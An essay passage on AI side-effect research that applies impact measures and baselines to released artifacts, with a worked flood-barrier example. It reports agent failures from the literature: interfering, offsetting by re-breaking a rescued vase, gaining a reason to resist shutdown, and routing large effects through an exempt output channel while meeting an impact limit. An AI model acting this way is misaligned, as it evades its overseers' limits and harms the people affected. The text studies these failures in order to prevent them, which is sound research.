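# Limiting the side effects of designed artifacts after their designer has gone

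## What an impact measure is, and what changes when it judges an artifact

Side-effect research is a branch of AI safety that aims to keep agents from changing more of the world than their tasks require. An agent is an AI system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, step by step, in pursuit of a goal. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, described a side effect on the podcast AXRP as an impact on the environment that the agent does not need to achieve its objective. Many methods in the field rely on an impact measure, a number for how much an action changes the world. The designer subtracts that number from the agent's score, so that needless change lowers the score.

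Artifacts have side effects too. Here, an artifact is anything that a person or an AI designs and releases, and that goes on having effects without further choices by its designer, such as a dam, a drug or a program left running on a server. Release is the moment when the designer builds, publishes or switches on the design and stops acting. Most of the consequences come after release. Little published work examines whether impact measures made for agents can assess artifacts, so anyone who wants an answer has to infer much of it from results about agents and from existing rules for physical devices.

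### Why penalise change in general

The usual statement of the problem comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because the reward doesn't depend on it. A designer who anticipates this can add a penalty for breaking the vase. But the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every such disruption. When an objective covers only one aspect of a large environment, disrupting the other aspects doesn't reduce the reward, so even a tiny gain on the task is enough to justify a large disruption elsewhere.

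*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides what the designer has to specify into the task and how the agent should treat everything else. Designers get the task roughly right because they were thinking about it when they built the agent. The second part resembles the frame problem of early AI research, the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

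Penalising change in general avoids the need to write that second part out. It presumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better. Amodei and colleagues add that side effects look alike across very different tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so one well-made penalty might serve many designs. They also concede that change is only a stand-in for harm to other people's interests, and that there is no reason to avoid a side effect everyone likes. This reasoning, including its weakness, also applies to artifacts, because it doesn't depend on whether an agent or an object causes the change.

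The idea is older than the 2016 paper. In the mid-1990s, researchers in automated planning were already asking how an agent could carry out orders without doing harm along the way. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, returned to the question in blog posts about far more powerful systems. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he worried that a superintelligent AI would have large effects even if its goal were simple. If it means to cover the universe in paperclips, for example, the result of the next election hardly matters. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* followed about a year later, in February 2013, with a worked, though admittedly unrealistic, example. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, developed these ideas into a general but still abstract framework. Researchers then developed concrete measures that could be run on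 a computer and tested them in gridworlds, small board-like simulations in which an agent moves one square at a time.

More recent work deals with language-model agents that use software tools. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly raised the question for these agents during evaluation, by testing them for risky actions. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort tool calls into five classes by what someone could restore afterwards. Their draft registry puts 115 of 536 tools in the most severe class.

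### The general penalty

In the formal setting, a state is a full description of the world at one moment, and an action is what the agent does in one step. Each pair of state and action gives a probability for every state that might come next. The agent collects a reward at each step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 20 steps away counts for about 82 per cent of an immediate one. One of the actions always amounts to doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines this action as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

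Most published proposals then fit one formula:

total reward = R_task(s) − λ · d(s, b)

The first term is the reward for the task in state s. The baseline b is the state with which the designer compares s, such as the world at the start or the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d turns the difference between s and b into a number. The penalty weight λ (some papers write μ or β) sets how much impact the designer will accept for a given amount of success. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend capping the task term and leaving the penalty uncapped, since otherwise a big enough success could outweigh any amount of damage. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the agent needs a model, which the formula doesn't show, to predict what its action will do. Without that prediction, it has no s to compare with b.

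Krakovna and colleagues explain the purpose of the weight with two examples. In one, an agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette. By default, both agents would do something irreversible, but the first can avoid breaking the vase by taking a little longer, while the second can't make an omelette without breaking eggs.

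Invented numbers show how a single formula can separate the two cases. Suppose the direct route earns 10 and the detour earns 9, and a broken vase counts as a deviation of 5. With the weight λ at 1, the direct route scores 10 − 5 = 5 and the detour scores 9, so the agent takes the detour. Now suppose the omelette earns 10 and the broken eggs count as a deviation of 2. Cooking scores 8 and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent cooks. Any weight between 0.2 and 5 gives both results without a rule about vases or eggs. Below 0.2 the agent breaks the vase, and above 5 it never cooks. The formula doesn't treat intended changes separately, so it penalizes the broken eggs even though breaking them is part of the task. The agent cooks only when the task reward is larger than that penalty.

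This is also why researchers mostly prefer to penalize side effects rather than prohibit them. A rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would stop it from breaking the vase, but would also stop it from making an omelette, no matter how much someone wanted one.

Two deviation measures dominate the literature. Relative reachability (RR), from Krakovna and colleagues, compares how easily the agent could reach each possible state of the world from the actual state and from the baseline, and penalizes the average reduction in reachability. Once a vase is broken, for example, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes any change, up or down, in how well the agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals, possibly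 random ones.

### From an agent's action to an artifact's release

The test case is an invented flood barrier. A river plain starts with 100 households and floods each year with probability 0.1 without the barrier and 0.01 with it. Each household that a flood reaches loses 1 unit. The number of households grows linearly, reaching 2,000 by year 40 with the barrier and 150 without it.

Carrying the agent's vocabulary over to such a thing is an inference, and it goes like this:

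| For an agent | For an artifact | For the flood barrier |
|---|---|---|
| an action | the release | completing the barrier and leaving |
| an episode, from first step to last | the service life | the decades for which the barrier stands |
| doing nothing | not releasing | leaving the river as it was |
| task reward | the benefit the artifact is for | fewer floods on the plain |

Part of this has a close precedent in Armstrong and Levinstein, who compare the world in which someone switches an AI on with the world in which the AI never comes on. The same comparison works for artifacts if "artifact" replaces "AI" and "release" replaces "switch on". "Doing nothing" may even be easier to define for an artifact. Krakovna remarked on AXRP that doing nothing is well defined in toy environments but much less so in the real world, and Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a heavy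 box, for which stopping suddenly is not passive. Nobody depends on an artifact before its release, so a designer who never releases the design has done nothing in a fairly plain sense, though it is harder to say what other people would have built instead.

The step from episode to service life is less comfortable. In the gridworlds an episode often lasts 20 steps, and the agent pays its penalty as it goes, with a new decision at each step. A barrier gets one decision. Whatever charge it is to bear, the designer has to work out in advance, from a forecast of the whole period. Written out for a design A, the general formula becomes something like

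score(A) = expected sum, for t from 0 to H, of γ^t · [R_task(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b_t)]

where t counts years since release, s_t is the predicted world with the artifact in it, b_t is the baseline for that year, and H is the horizon, the length of time after release over which effects count. The designer computes the score for each candidate design, and for releasing nothing, and picks the highest. All the terms come from the agent literature. What is new is that nobody observes any of them before the decision: s_t for year 40 is a prediction, and the designer will not be around to compare it with what happens.

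Constraining the AI that designs an artifact does not necessarily limit the artifact's own side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein looked at a version of this constraint for a different reason. An AI whose every effect must be small is not much use, so they let it send out a message and exempt the message's content from the limit. This blocks other routes by which the AI might influence the world, but it does not make the message safe, as they point out, and the risk is then concentrated in the output. A design is such an output. An AI could keep its other effects small while it designs the barrier, send the plans through the exempt channel, and fully satisfy its limit without anyone having measured what the barrier does to the plain.

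### What does not carry over

An impact measure is harder to apply to an artifact because the designer cannot correct anything later, the artifact may have no choices of its own to penalise, and most of its effects come about through other people's actions.

The loss of correction matters most, because correction is a large part of why agent researchers wanted a penalty. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli describe design as a game played in rounds, in which the designers specify a reward, the agent pursues it, and the designers see what went wrong and amend the reward. In their example, a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because its reward was badly specified, and fixing the reward afterwards does not restore the equipment. The penalty is meant to keep the world in a condition where a corrected agent can still do what the designers wanted all along.

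Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, made that reasoning exact. Their agent does not know its true goal, only a range of plausible ones, and at every step there is a fixed probability p that the human reveals which is right. They proved that until then the agent does best by maximising

(1 − p) · (average reward of the present state) + p · (average value attainable from that state once the goal is known)

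with both averages taken over the plausible goals and with future steps discounted at (1 − p)γ. The second term is the one that preserves options. With p at 0.1 it carries a tenth of the weight. As the expected wait for a correction grows without limit, the term drops out, and the agent can do no better than maximise the average reward.

By inference, p is zero for an artifact whose designer has gone. Read literally, the theorem then removes the reason to keep options open for the designer. Side effects still matter, because harms that the designer can foresee lower the average reward, and because many other people, such as the residents, the water authority and whoever inherits the maintenance, will want to be able to change course. A penalty on an artifact therefore has to be justified by their future choices, an argument the agent papers do not make.

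Designers often do return to what they made, as when companies recall cars or patch software. A program that its makers update every week sits somewhere between an artifact and an agent, with a p well above zero. But the remedies proposed for agents are not available for artifacts that nobody returns to. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses reward functions that are fixed once, before the agent learns about its environment, and considers learning human preferences during operation as one possible way out. A concrete wall also has a fixed specification, but it cannot learn. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* lists among its requirements that a method should give safety guarantees before an agent first acts in the real world. For an agent, this demanding standard applies to the first of many actions, whereas an artifact's release is the only action.

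Other people can sometimes undo what the designer cannot. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) counts a side effect as reversible if either the agent or some outside intervention can reverse it. For an artifact, only outside intervention remains. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing a software agent's action exactly: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. Publishing a design breaks the last condition. In one of their tests, a second person added to a file after the agent had edited it, and restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the second person's work. Demolishing the barrier in year 40 would cause a similar problem on a larger scale, because it would return the river to its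 old course but would not give back a plain with 100 households on it.

A penalty works on an agent because the agent compares its available actions and picks one with a lower penalty. The barrier has no actions to compare, so the penalty has to apply earlier, to the designer's choice among a high wall, a low one, a movable gate and no barrier. Some artifacts, such as a program that trades shares, do select actions after release, and a designer could also build a penalty into these.

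Even then the standard measures fit badly, because they refer to the agent. Naiff and Goel call RR and AUP "indexical" because both measure a change by its effect on the agent's own ability to reach states or achieve goals. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise observes that AUP and a related method protect the agent's own options. A wall makes no choices, so it can "reach" only the states that are going to happen anyway. Applied literally to a wall, RR therefore only compares two forecasts and no longer registers lost options. The designer must choose whose options to measure in place of the agent's.

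In most of the gridworld experiments, other people hardly do anything. One of the environments in *Conservative Agency* contains a human who paces back and forth, and the agent only has to avoid bumping into them. The 2022 theorem by Turner and colleagues assumes that the human's actions never affect what happens next in the world, and that the human only announces the true goal. With an artifact the roles are reversed, because the designer no longer gives any guidance while everyone else goes on acting. Side effects can then come about through other people's decisions, rather than directly, as when a robot hits a vase and breaks it. The barrier does the same thing in year 40 as it did in year 1, but the plain fills up because families decide that it is now a reasonable place to live, builders put up houses for them, and perhaps a bank looks at the flood record and agrees to lend.

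So the forecast inside the penalty has to include what people will do, and the penalty can only be as good as that forecast. A designer who assumed that the plain would stay at 100 households would forecast the river correctly but miss most of the difference between the two versions of year 40. The concession by Amodei and colleagues also matters more here, because the newcomers chose to come and may welcome some of the change they bring about.

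## Choosing the baseline

To measure the flood barrier's impact in year 40, the designer has to compare the forecast for the plain with a baseline. The barrier's effect on flood losses can come out as good or bad, and large or small, depending on which of several reasonable baselines the designer picks. Agent researchers were the first to run into this problem, in very small simulated worlds, and much of what they learned is about the odd things an agent does when its baseline is poor.

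### Three baselines for an agent

The simplest choice is the starting-state baseline, the state of the world when the agent began. In the general formula, b is then s_0 at every step, so nobody has to estimate what would have happened without the agent. But the world also changes on its own, and the penalty covers those changes along with the agent's. Turner and colleagues mention the moving hands of a clock. With this baseline, their movement adds to the agent's penalty, and the agent could reduce the penalty by stopping the clock. This is interference, in which the agent tries to stay near the baseline by preventing changes that people or nature would have brought about.

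With an inaction baseline, b is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The clock runs in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for its movement. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI never turns on as their baseline. This comparison requires some chance that the AI stays off, so they imagine sending the start signal down a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it.

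Later papers mostly replace the "never switched on" baseline with an agent that is present but takes the do-nothing action at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two baselines differ slightly, because an agent can influence its surroundings just by being there, as when a parked robot blocks a corridor.

The inaction baseline can cause a different problem, offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own effects to return to the baseline. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing things that someone has thrown away by mistake. If it rescues a vase, it receives a penalty at every step that the vase continues to exist, because the vase would not exist had the robot done nothing. After collecting the reward, the robot therefore throws the vase away.

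To prevent this, Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The robot is penalized for lifting the vase only once, at the moment it does so. After that, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so undoing the rescue would not reduce the penalty. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts this baseline, for the same two reasons.

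Each choice also depends on an assumption about how the world comes to be well arranged. According to Turner and colleagues, a designer who chooses the starting-state baseline assumes that the world starts out well arranged, and one who chooses the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange it well. A designer who chooses the stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does.

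### The Sushi and Vase tests

Krakovna and colleagues built two small gridworlds, one to test for interference and the other for offsetting. The first, Sushi, is a restaurant with a conveyor belt that carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. If the dish reaches the end, a hungry person eats it. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. The agent interferes if it knocks the dish off to prevent the person from eating the sushi, since eating it would irreversibly change the world from its starting state.

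In the Vase environment, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 if it removes the vase before then. It has 20 steps in each episode and moving carries no penalty, so it should take the vase off and then stay put. Offsetting means putting the vase back on the belt to break.

The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. They trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000. The researchers combined each of the three baselines with several deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility (the measure behind AUP), and unreachability, a cruder measure of only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the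 behaviour the test was designed to detect. For each combination, they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best, so a score of 0 can't be due to a badly chosen weight.

In the Sushi environment, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0, so adding either penalty made the agent do worse. With either inaction baseline, every measure scored close to 1. Unreachability avoided the failure even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choice.

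The pattern reversed in Vase. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Every measure did well with the starting-state baseline, since the vase is intact at the start, and with the stepwise baseline. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability in its usual discounted form scored 0, because the agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward of 50, and put the vase back on.

Some measures did not always produce offsetting under the inaction baseline. A measure that counts only losses of reachability, and ignores how long it takes to reach a state, does not penalize lifting the vase, because the agent could always put it back. The agent therefore has no penalty to offset. Attainable utility, when it counted only losses, avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to incomplete learning. Every measure that counted gains as well as losses produced offsetting.

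In both tests, even a very small penalty can decide whether the agent behaves badly, because knocking the sushi off takes no extra steps and putting the vase back loses the agent nothing once it has its reward. The experiments therefore show which behaviour each baseline encourages, but not how strongly.

A later version of Sushi gives some idea of how strong the incentive to interfere can be. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) changed the layout so that the agent has to take a longer path to reach the dish. They also gave the agent an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. With no baseline, it took the detour and interfered once per episode. It stopped interfering when they added a do-nothing baseline, which gave it no credit for tasks that would have become impossible anyway. When a neural network estimated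 the extra reward, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. Turner and colleagues found the same faults in AUP by changing one design choice at a time. The version with a starting-state baseline blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and the version with an inaction baseline put the vase back.

The 2020 paper also defines interference precisely enough to prove results about it. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, when the task reward is removed and only the side-effect term remains, some behaviour scores better than the default. In the paper's smallest example, the world moves permanently from one state to another by default, and the agent has one other action, which keeps it in the first state. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent without a baseline prefers to keep the world in the first state unless future tasks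 that need the second state are at least 100 times as likely as those that need the first. Krakovna and colleagues proved that adding the baseline removes this incentive in a deterministic world.

### The open door

The stepwise baseline appears to perform best on these tests, but in the 2020 paper Krakovna and colleagues recommended the inaction baseline because of delayed effects.

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. Just before the vase hits the ground, it is already in mid-air, so it would break even if the agent did nothing from then on. Comparing the actual state with the result of doing nothing from the previous state therefore shows no difference when the vase breaks. The usual fix is a rollout, which simulates what happens next from both the actual state and the baseline state, so that the future breakage shows up as a difference when the agent lets go.

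Even with rollouts, an agent may have no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. In the paper's example, an agent must open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent receives the penalty for it when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, though, doing nothing leaves the door open and the vase broken, so the broken vase is now part of the baseline. Walking away adds no further penalty and closing the door doesn't cancel the earlier one, so the agent has no reason to save the vase. Under the inaction baseline, the comparison is with a house whose door never opened, and the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door behind it.

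The same fault is more alarming when a self-driving car accelerates towards a red light while someone is crossing. The stepwise penalty applies when the car accelerates. After that, the car will run the light if it does nothing, so hitting the pedestrian adds no further penalty, but braking may add one because it departs from that default.

Closing the door and braking at the light are both offsetting, since the agent undoes something it did earlier. If the baseline removes every reason to offset, the agent leaves the door open, but a baseline that keeps those reasons allows it to smash the vase it has just rescued. Krakovna's group proposed keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. If the agent is rewarded in every state in which the vase is intact, instead of once for lifting it, it loses reward by breaking the vase and still gains by closing the door.

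Lindner and colleagues doubt the proposal to keep rewarding an agent after it finishes a task so that it won't undo the task. First, the states that follow a finished task can have bad side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also be large enough to make it seek out those states anyway. Second, many tasks have no finished state and instead give reward continuously. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

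Lindner and colleagues prefer to separate good offsetting from bad by cause. Opening the door is a means to the task, while the unbroken vase is a consequence of it and probably the reason somebody wanted the task done. Given a causal graph, with an arrow from each event to its effects, the agent should leave alone anything that follows from reaching the goal and be free to undo the rest. They work this out only for tasks with a definite goal state and leave the general case open.

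Even there the rule may protect too many consequences. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on an AI alignment reference site, describes an AI tasked with painting all cars pink. People will notice that their cars are pink, and nobody wants the AI to prevent this consequence of the finished task. But if the paint is made of self-replicating machines, their spread is also a consequence of the finished task. The designer seems to need a view about which consequences are good to tell these two apart, and impact measures were meant to make such a view unnecessary.

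The barrier raises this difficulty. Its goal is to make the plain flood less often. Less frequent flooding lowers losses for the original 100 households, but it also attracts nearly 2,000 others. Because both consequences follow from the goal, the causal rule would shield the unwanted one along with the wanted one.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines are based on the assumption that doing nothing is an acceptable point of comparison. Lindner and colleagues object that it often isn't. For example, an agent that stops steering on a highway will crash. The danger is worst for the stepwise baseline, in which the agent becomes passive partway through a task, but it can also arise at the start if the agent takes over a moving car from a human.

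Krakovna and colleagues answer in the 2020 paper that the baseline represents what happens by default, whether or not that is safe. If things go badly while the agent does nothing, the agent did not cause it, and the baseline is meant to prevent it from being penalized for such outcomes. This is a fair defence of a baseline in which the agent is never switched on. It is weaker when the agent is already acting, and their own earlier paper gives a counterexample in which the agent is driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then brings no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway, so the disastrous baseline hides ordinary damage that the agent does cause.

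Not releasing an artifact is usually safe, but replacements can be an exception. If an old levee is crumbling, it will fail without a new barrier, so even a barrier with a serious design fault could look good compared with not releasing one.

### One release makes one comparison

Researchers studying agents spent years on the choice between the inaction and stepwise baselines. For an artifact that is released once, with no later choices, the two baselines are the same. This follows from the definitions, though no one seems to have published it for artifacts.

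At the first step, the designer releases the barrier. The inaction baseline is then the world in which the designer did not release it. The stepwise baseline replaces only the latest action with doing nothing, and the latest action was the release, so it is the same world. From the second step on, the designer is already doing nothing, so the replacement changes nothing and the stepwise baseline is the same as the actual world.

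Without rollouts, therefore, the stepwise baseline measures only what the barrier has changed by the end of that first step. On the day it opens, 100 households still live on the plain, and their expected loss falls from 10 a year to 1. The designer would record a gain of 9 and count no later effects. With rollouts, the designer simulates two futures from the first step, one with the barrier and one without. The inaction baseline compares the same two futures year by year.

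Naiff and Goel come close to this result for agents. They observe that if an agent picks a whole plan for a period, instead of one action at a time, a stepwise comparison of the plan becomes an inaction baseline that starts when the plan does. It then has the same faults as an inaction baseline, because it can lead to offsetting within the period and it misses effects after the period ends. An artifact is a plan that nobody can revise, so its period is the whole horizon.

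So the artifact's designer needs only the no-release baseline, which is the world as it would have developed had the artifact never been released. This is somewhat awkward because the stepwise baseline assumes that people keep rearranging the world around the artifact, and of the three assumptions Turner and colleagues describe, that is the realistic one for an artifact. Once the two baselines have merged, only the forecast can account for people's responses.

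The baselines differ again once there are further choices to make. Suppose a computer controls a movable gate in the barrier. Each closing of the gate is then an action. The stepwise baseline compares it with leaving the gate open that day, while the no-release baseline is still a river with no gate.

Side effects can build up over successive versions if each version is compared only with the one before. For example, a company might update a route-finding program ten times, with each update sending another 1 per cent of a region's traffic through a village. If a rule allows each release to shift up to 2 per cent of the traffic, every update passes when compared with the previous version. But the third update breaks the rule when compared with a world without the program, and by the tenth the village has an extra 10 per cent of the region's traffic.

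Insurance theory offers a way to stop this kind of splitting. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that software agents pay a toll before each action with outside consequences. Within a fixed boundary, such as one company over one period, the toll is the increase in a charge on cumulative exposure:

toll = Φ(exposure after the action) − Φ(exposure before it)

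When we add up the tolls, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the charge on the final exposure minus the charge on the initial one, so ten small steps incur the same total toll as one big step. Chen stresses that this result holds only inside the boundary, and an operator who can start a new session or act through a proxy can reset the count. A company could do the equivalent with artifacts by releasing each version through a different subsidiary.

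### Offsetting that has to be built in

Unlike an agent that can come back and close a door, a designer who has gone can offset an artifact's effects only through its design. For example, a door with a spring can close itself, a program can delete its temporary files when it finishes, and a surgical thread can dissolve once the wound has healed. In each case the artifact removes an effect that was only a means to its purpose, and a no-release baseline rightly favours it over a version that leaves the effect behind.

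The same baseline can favour a horrible design. Arbital describes an AI told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, which does so and then keeps the world's death statistics where they would have been. An AI that takes no action after designing the medicine would have to build that correction into the pill, which would cure the disease and then kill the patient on the day the disease would have. If deviation is measured only by when people die, the pill's deviation from the no-release baseline is zero.

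The pill's score depends on what the task reward measures. The pill earns the full reward if each remission is rewarded, but not if each year that the patient is alive is rewarded, because the patient gains no years. Krakovna's group proposed the same kind of fix for the vase, and it suits artifacts fairly well because a design's score already adds up its benefits year by year.

The objections of Lindner and colleagues still apply in part, because the incentive to avoid shutdown can affect an agent's choice of design even when the artifact, such as a wall, can't resist being switched off. Suppose an AI compares designs by their total benefit over a century. Among walls that protect equally well, it has a reason to prefer the one that residents would find hardest to dismantle, because an early demolition would end the benefits.

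Naiff and Goel largely accept offsetting soon after the event, as when a robot shuts a door before leaving, but they warn that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on it. Suppose the barrier's designer adds a mechanism that permanently opens it in year 40. From then on, the river runs just as it would have without the barrier, so measuring only the river would show no deviation from the baseline. But 2,000 households now live on the plain, and their expected loss rises from 20 to 200 a year.

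The barrier example also shows the difference between interference and offsetting. Without the barrier, the plain would still have grown from 100 households to 150 by year 40. A design that held the number at 100, perhaps by cutting off the only good building land, would be interfering, because it would turn away 50 households that would have come anyway. A starting-state baseline encourages this. A design that held the number at 150 would be offsetting, because it would cancel only the growth that the barrier itself causes. It would keep the expected loss at 150 × 0.01 = 1.5 a year. It is hard to say whether this offsetting is good, since it would spare some people a flood but deny many more a home they would have chosen.

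### The barrier in year 40

In year 40, with the barrier standing, 2,000 households each face a flood with probability 0.01, so the expected loss is 2,000 × 0.01 = 20 flooded households a year. Whether that is a large loss depends on the baseline it is compared with.

| Baseline | Households × yearly flood probability | Expected loss per year | The barrier, by comparison | What the comparison helps to decide |
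|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state: the plain just before release | 100 × 0.1 | 10 | 10 worse | Whether yearly losses are higher than when the builders arrived |
| No release: the plain in year 40 had nobody built the barrier | 150 × 0.1 | 15 | 5 worse | What difference the release has made |
| Rival design: a dyke that would have drawn 1,500 households | 1,500 × 0.02 | 30 | 10 better | Whether the designer picked the better of two designs |
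| Withdrawal: the barrier disappears now | 2,000 × 0.1 | 200 | 180 better | Whether to remove the barrier |

These results are all correct and consistent with each other. The barrier has raised the plain's flood losses, a dyke would have raised them further, and taking the barrier away today would be a disaster. Someone who wants to limit the side effects of a release needs the no-release comparison, because only that one isolates what the release caused. The starting-state figure is twice as bad because 50 more households would have moved to the plain even without the barrier, adding 5 a year to expected losses.

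These figures count only losses and leave out what the newcomers gain by living there. They are also signed, so "better" and "worse" are judgements of performance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the side-effects literature uses a baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging how good the outcome is. A measure that counts change in either direction, as AUP does, would rank the withdrawal comparison as by far the largest impact in the table, although that comparison favours the barrier most.

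The comparison also has to use probabilities. Lindner and colleagues, following Armstrong and Levinstein, suggest comparing the range of outcomes with and without the agent instead of two particular courses of events, because in a chaotic world any two courses will differ for reasons that don't matter. In 99 years out of 100 the barrier holds, nobody loses anything, and the plain does at least as well as it would have without it, but in the remaining year 2,000 households flood. A designer who simulated one year of each world would almost certainly conclude that the barrier had done no harm.

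The rival-design baseline has no standard counterpart among the agent baselines, but *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from a related field, uses something similar. It defines harm by comparing two available actions. When one action does better on average, a person suffers harm if their own outcome under it is worse than it would have been under the other. A design can therefore beat its rival on average and still leave some people worse off. The barrier beats the dyke by an average of 10 units a year, but it draws 500 households that the dyke would not have drawn. If they would otherwise have lived somewhere dry, each has a 1 in 100 chance every year of a loss it would have avoided.

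Withdrawal differs from the other baselines because it treats the barrier as an agent that someone could switch off. Switching off an agent is much the same as leaving it alone, but a barrier left alone goes on holding back the river. The withdrawal baseline therefore has the winding-road problem, because the alternative is so bad that almost any fault in the barrier looks small by comparison. It is the right comparison for a council deciding whether to demolish the barrier, but a poor one for judging whether anyone should have built it.

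### How a designer can exploit the choice

If the designer also chooses the baseline, the penalty may have very little effect. In the table, the same barrier ranges from 10 worse to 180 better depending on the baseline, and the designer can adjust each baseline further.

If the baseline is the starting state, the designer can choose the date on which it is recorded. Suppose a builder removes an old levee to make room for a barrier, then records the state of the plain just before release. The barrier will be compared with a plain that the builder left unprotected. An evaluator should set the date before any preparatory work begins.

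The no-release baseline depends on a forecast that nobody can check, because the barrier was built. The designer can therefore dispute how much the population would have grown without it, and a fairly modest disagreement turns harm into benefit. If the plain would have reached 200 households without the barrier, its expected loss would have been 20, and the barrier would have changed nothing on this measure. If it would have reached 300, the expected loss would have been 30, and the barrier would have reduced it by 10.

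Comparing with real places that never built a barrier is of limited use. A town without one may be poorer or stand on a calmer river, and the comparison would include the effects of those differences too. Armstrong and Levinstein's gas avoids this problem because whether it blocks the signal does not depend on anything else of interest. Few artifacts allow a comparison like this, although a randomized, placebo-controlled drug trial comes close.

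The designer can also claim that somebody else would have built the barrier anyway. Armstrong and Levinstein touch on this in a footnote, where they say that people will probably try again if the signal fails to get through. Arbital describes a stronger version, which it credits to Armstrong. Two AIs have the same task, and each would do all of it if the other did nothing. Each compares the world with one in which it stays idle, finds almost no difference, and concludes that it has almost no impact, even though together they change a great deal. Two firms with nearly identical products could each truthfully make the same claim. One remedy is to define the no-release world as one in which nobody releases a design of this kind. That makes the baseline less realistic as a forecast, but it stops each firm from using the other as an excuse.

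A related baseline is what people would have done for themselves. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, which proposes a baseline for agents that may hand any decision back to a human. It is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. For the barrier, the baseline would be the protection that residents would have achieved with sandbags, warnings and stilts.

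Under the rival-design baseline, the designer has an incentive to pick a weak rival, and can leave out better ones without saying anything false. The dyke in the table does badly because it draws 1,500 households. Any dyke with the same flood probability of 0.02 that drew fewer than 1,000 would have lower expected losses than the barrier.

A designer judged against the withdrawal baseline does best by attracting as many people as possible into the path of the water. Removing the barrier raises each household's expected annual loss from 0.01 to 0.1, so every family that moves in improves the barrier's score by 0.09 a year. Against the no-release baseline, the same family lowers the score by 0.01 a year.

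Chen's paper contains a rule aimed at this kind of manipulation. Each action that carries a toll has a safe default, the least committing action that still serves the same intention. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for making a trade is making it on paper only. The toll is the risk of acting minus the risk of taking the default. The contract fixes the defaults in advance, because an operator who could choose among them after seeing the toll would naturally pick the one that made it smallest. The toll has a definite value only once the parties have agreed on the default and the other terms, and Chen doesn't claim that this value is the only correct one.

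The same practice would suit artifacts. Somebody other than the designer, such as a river authority, could write down the no-release forecast of 150 households in year 40 and a flood one year in ten before seeing any designs. The forecast might still be wrong, but the builder could make the barrier compare better only by changing it or by openly disputing the authority's numbers.

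## Measuring the difference: whose options count

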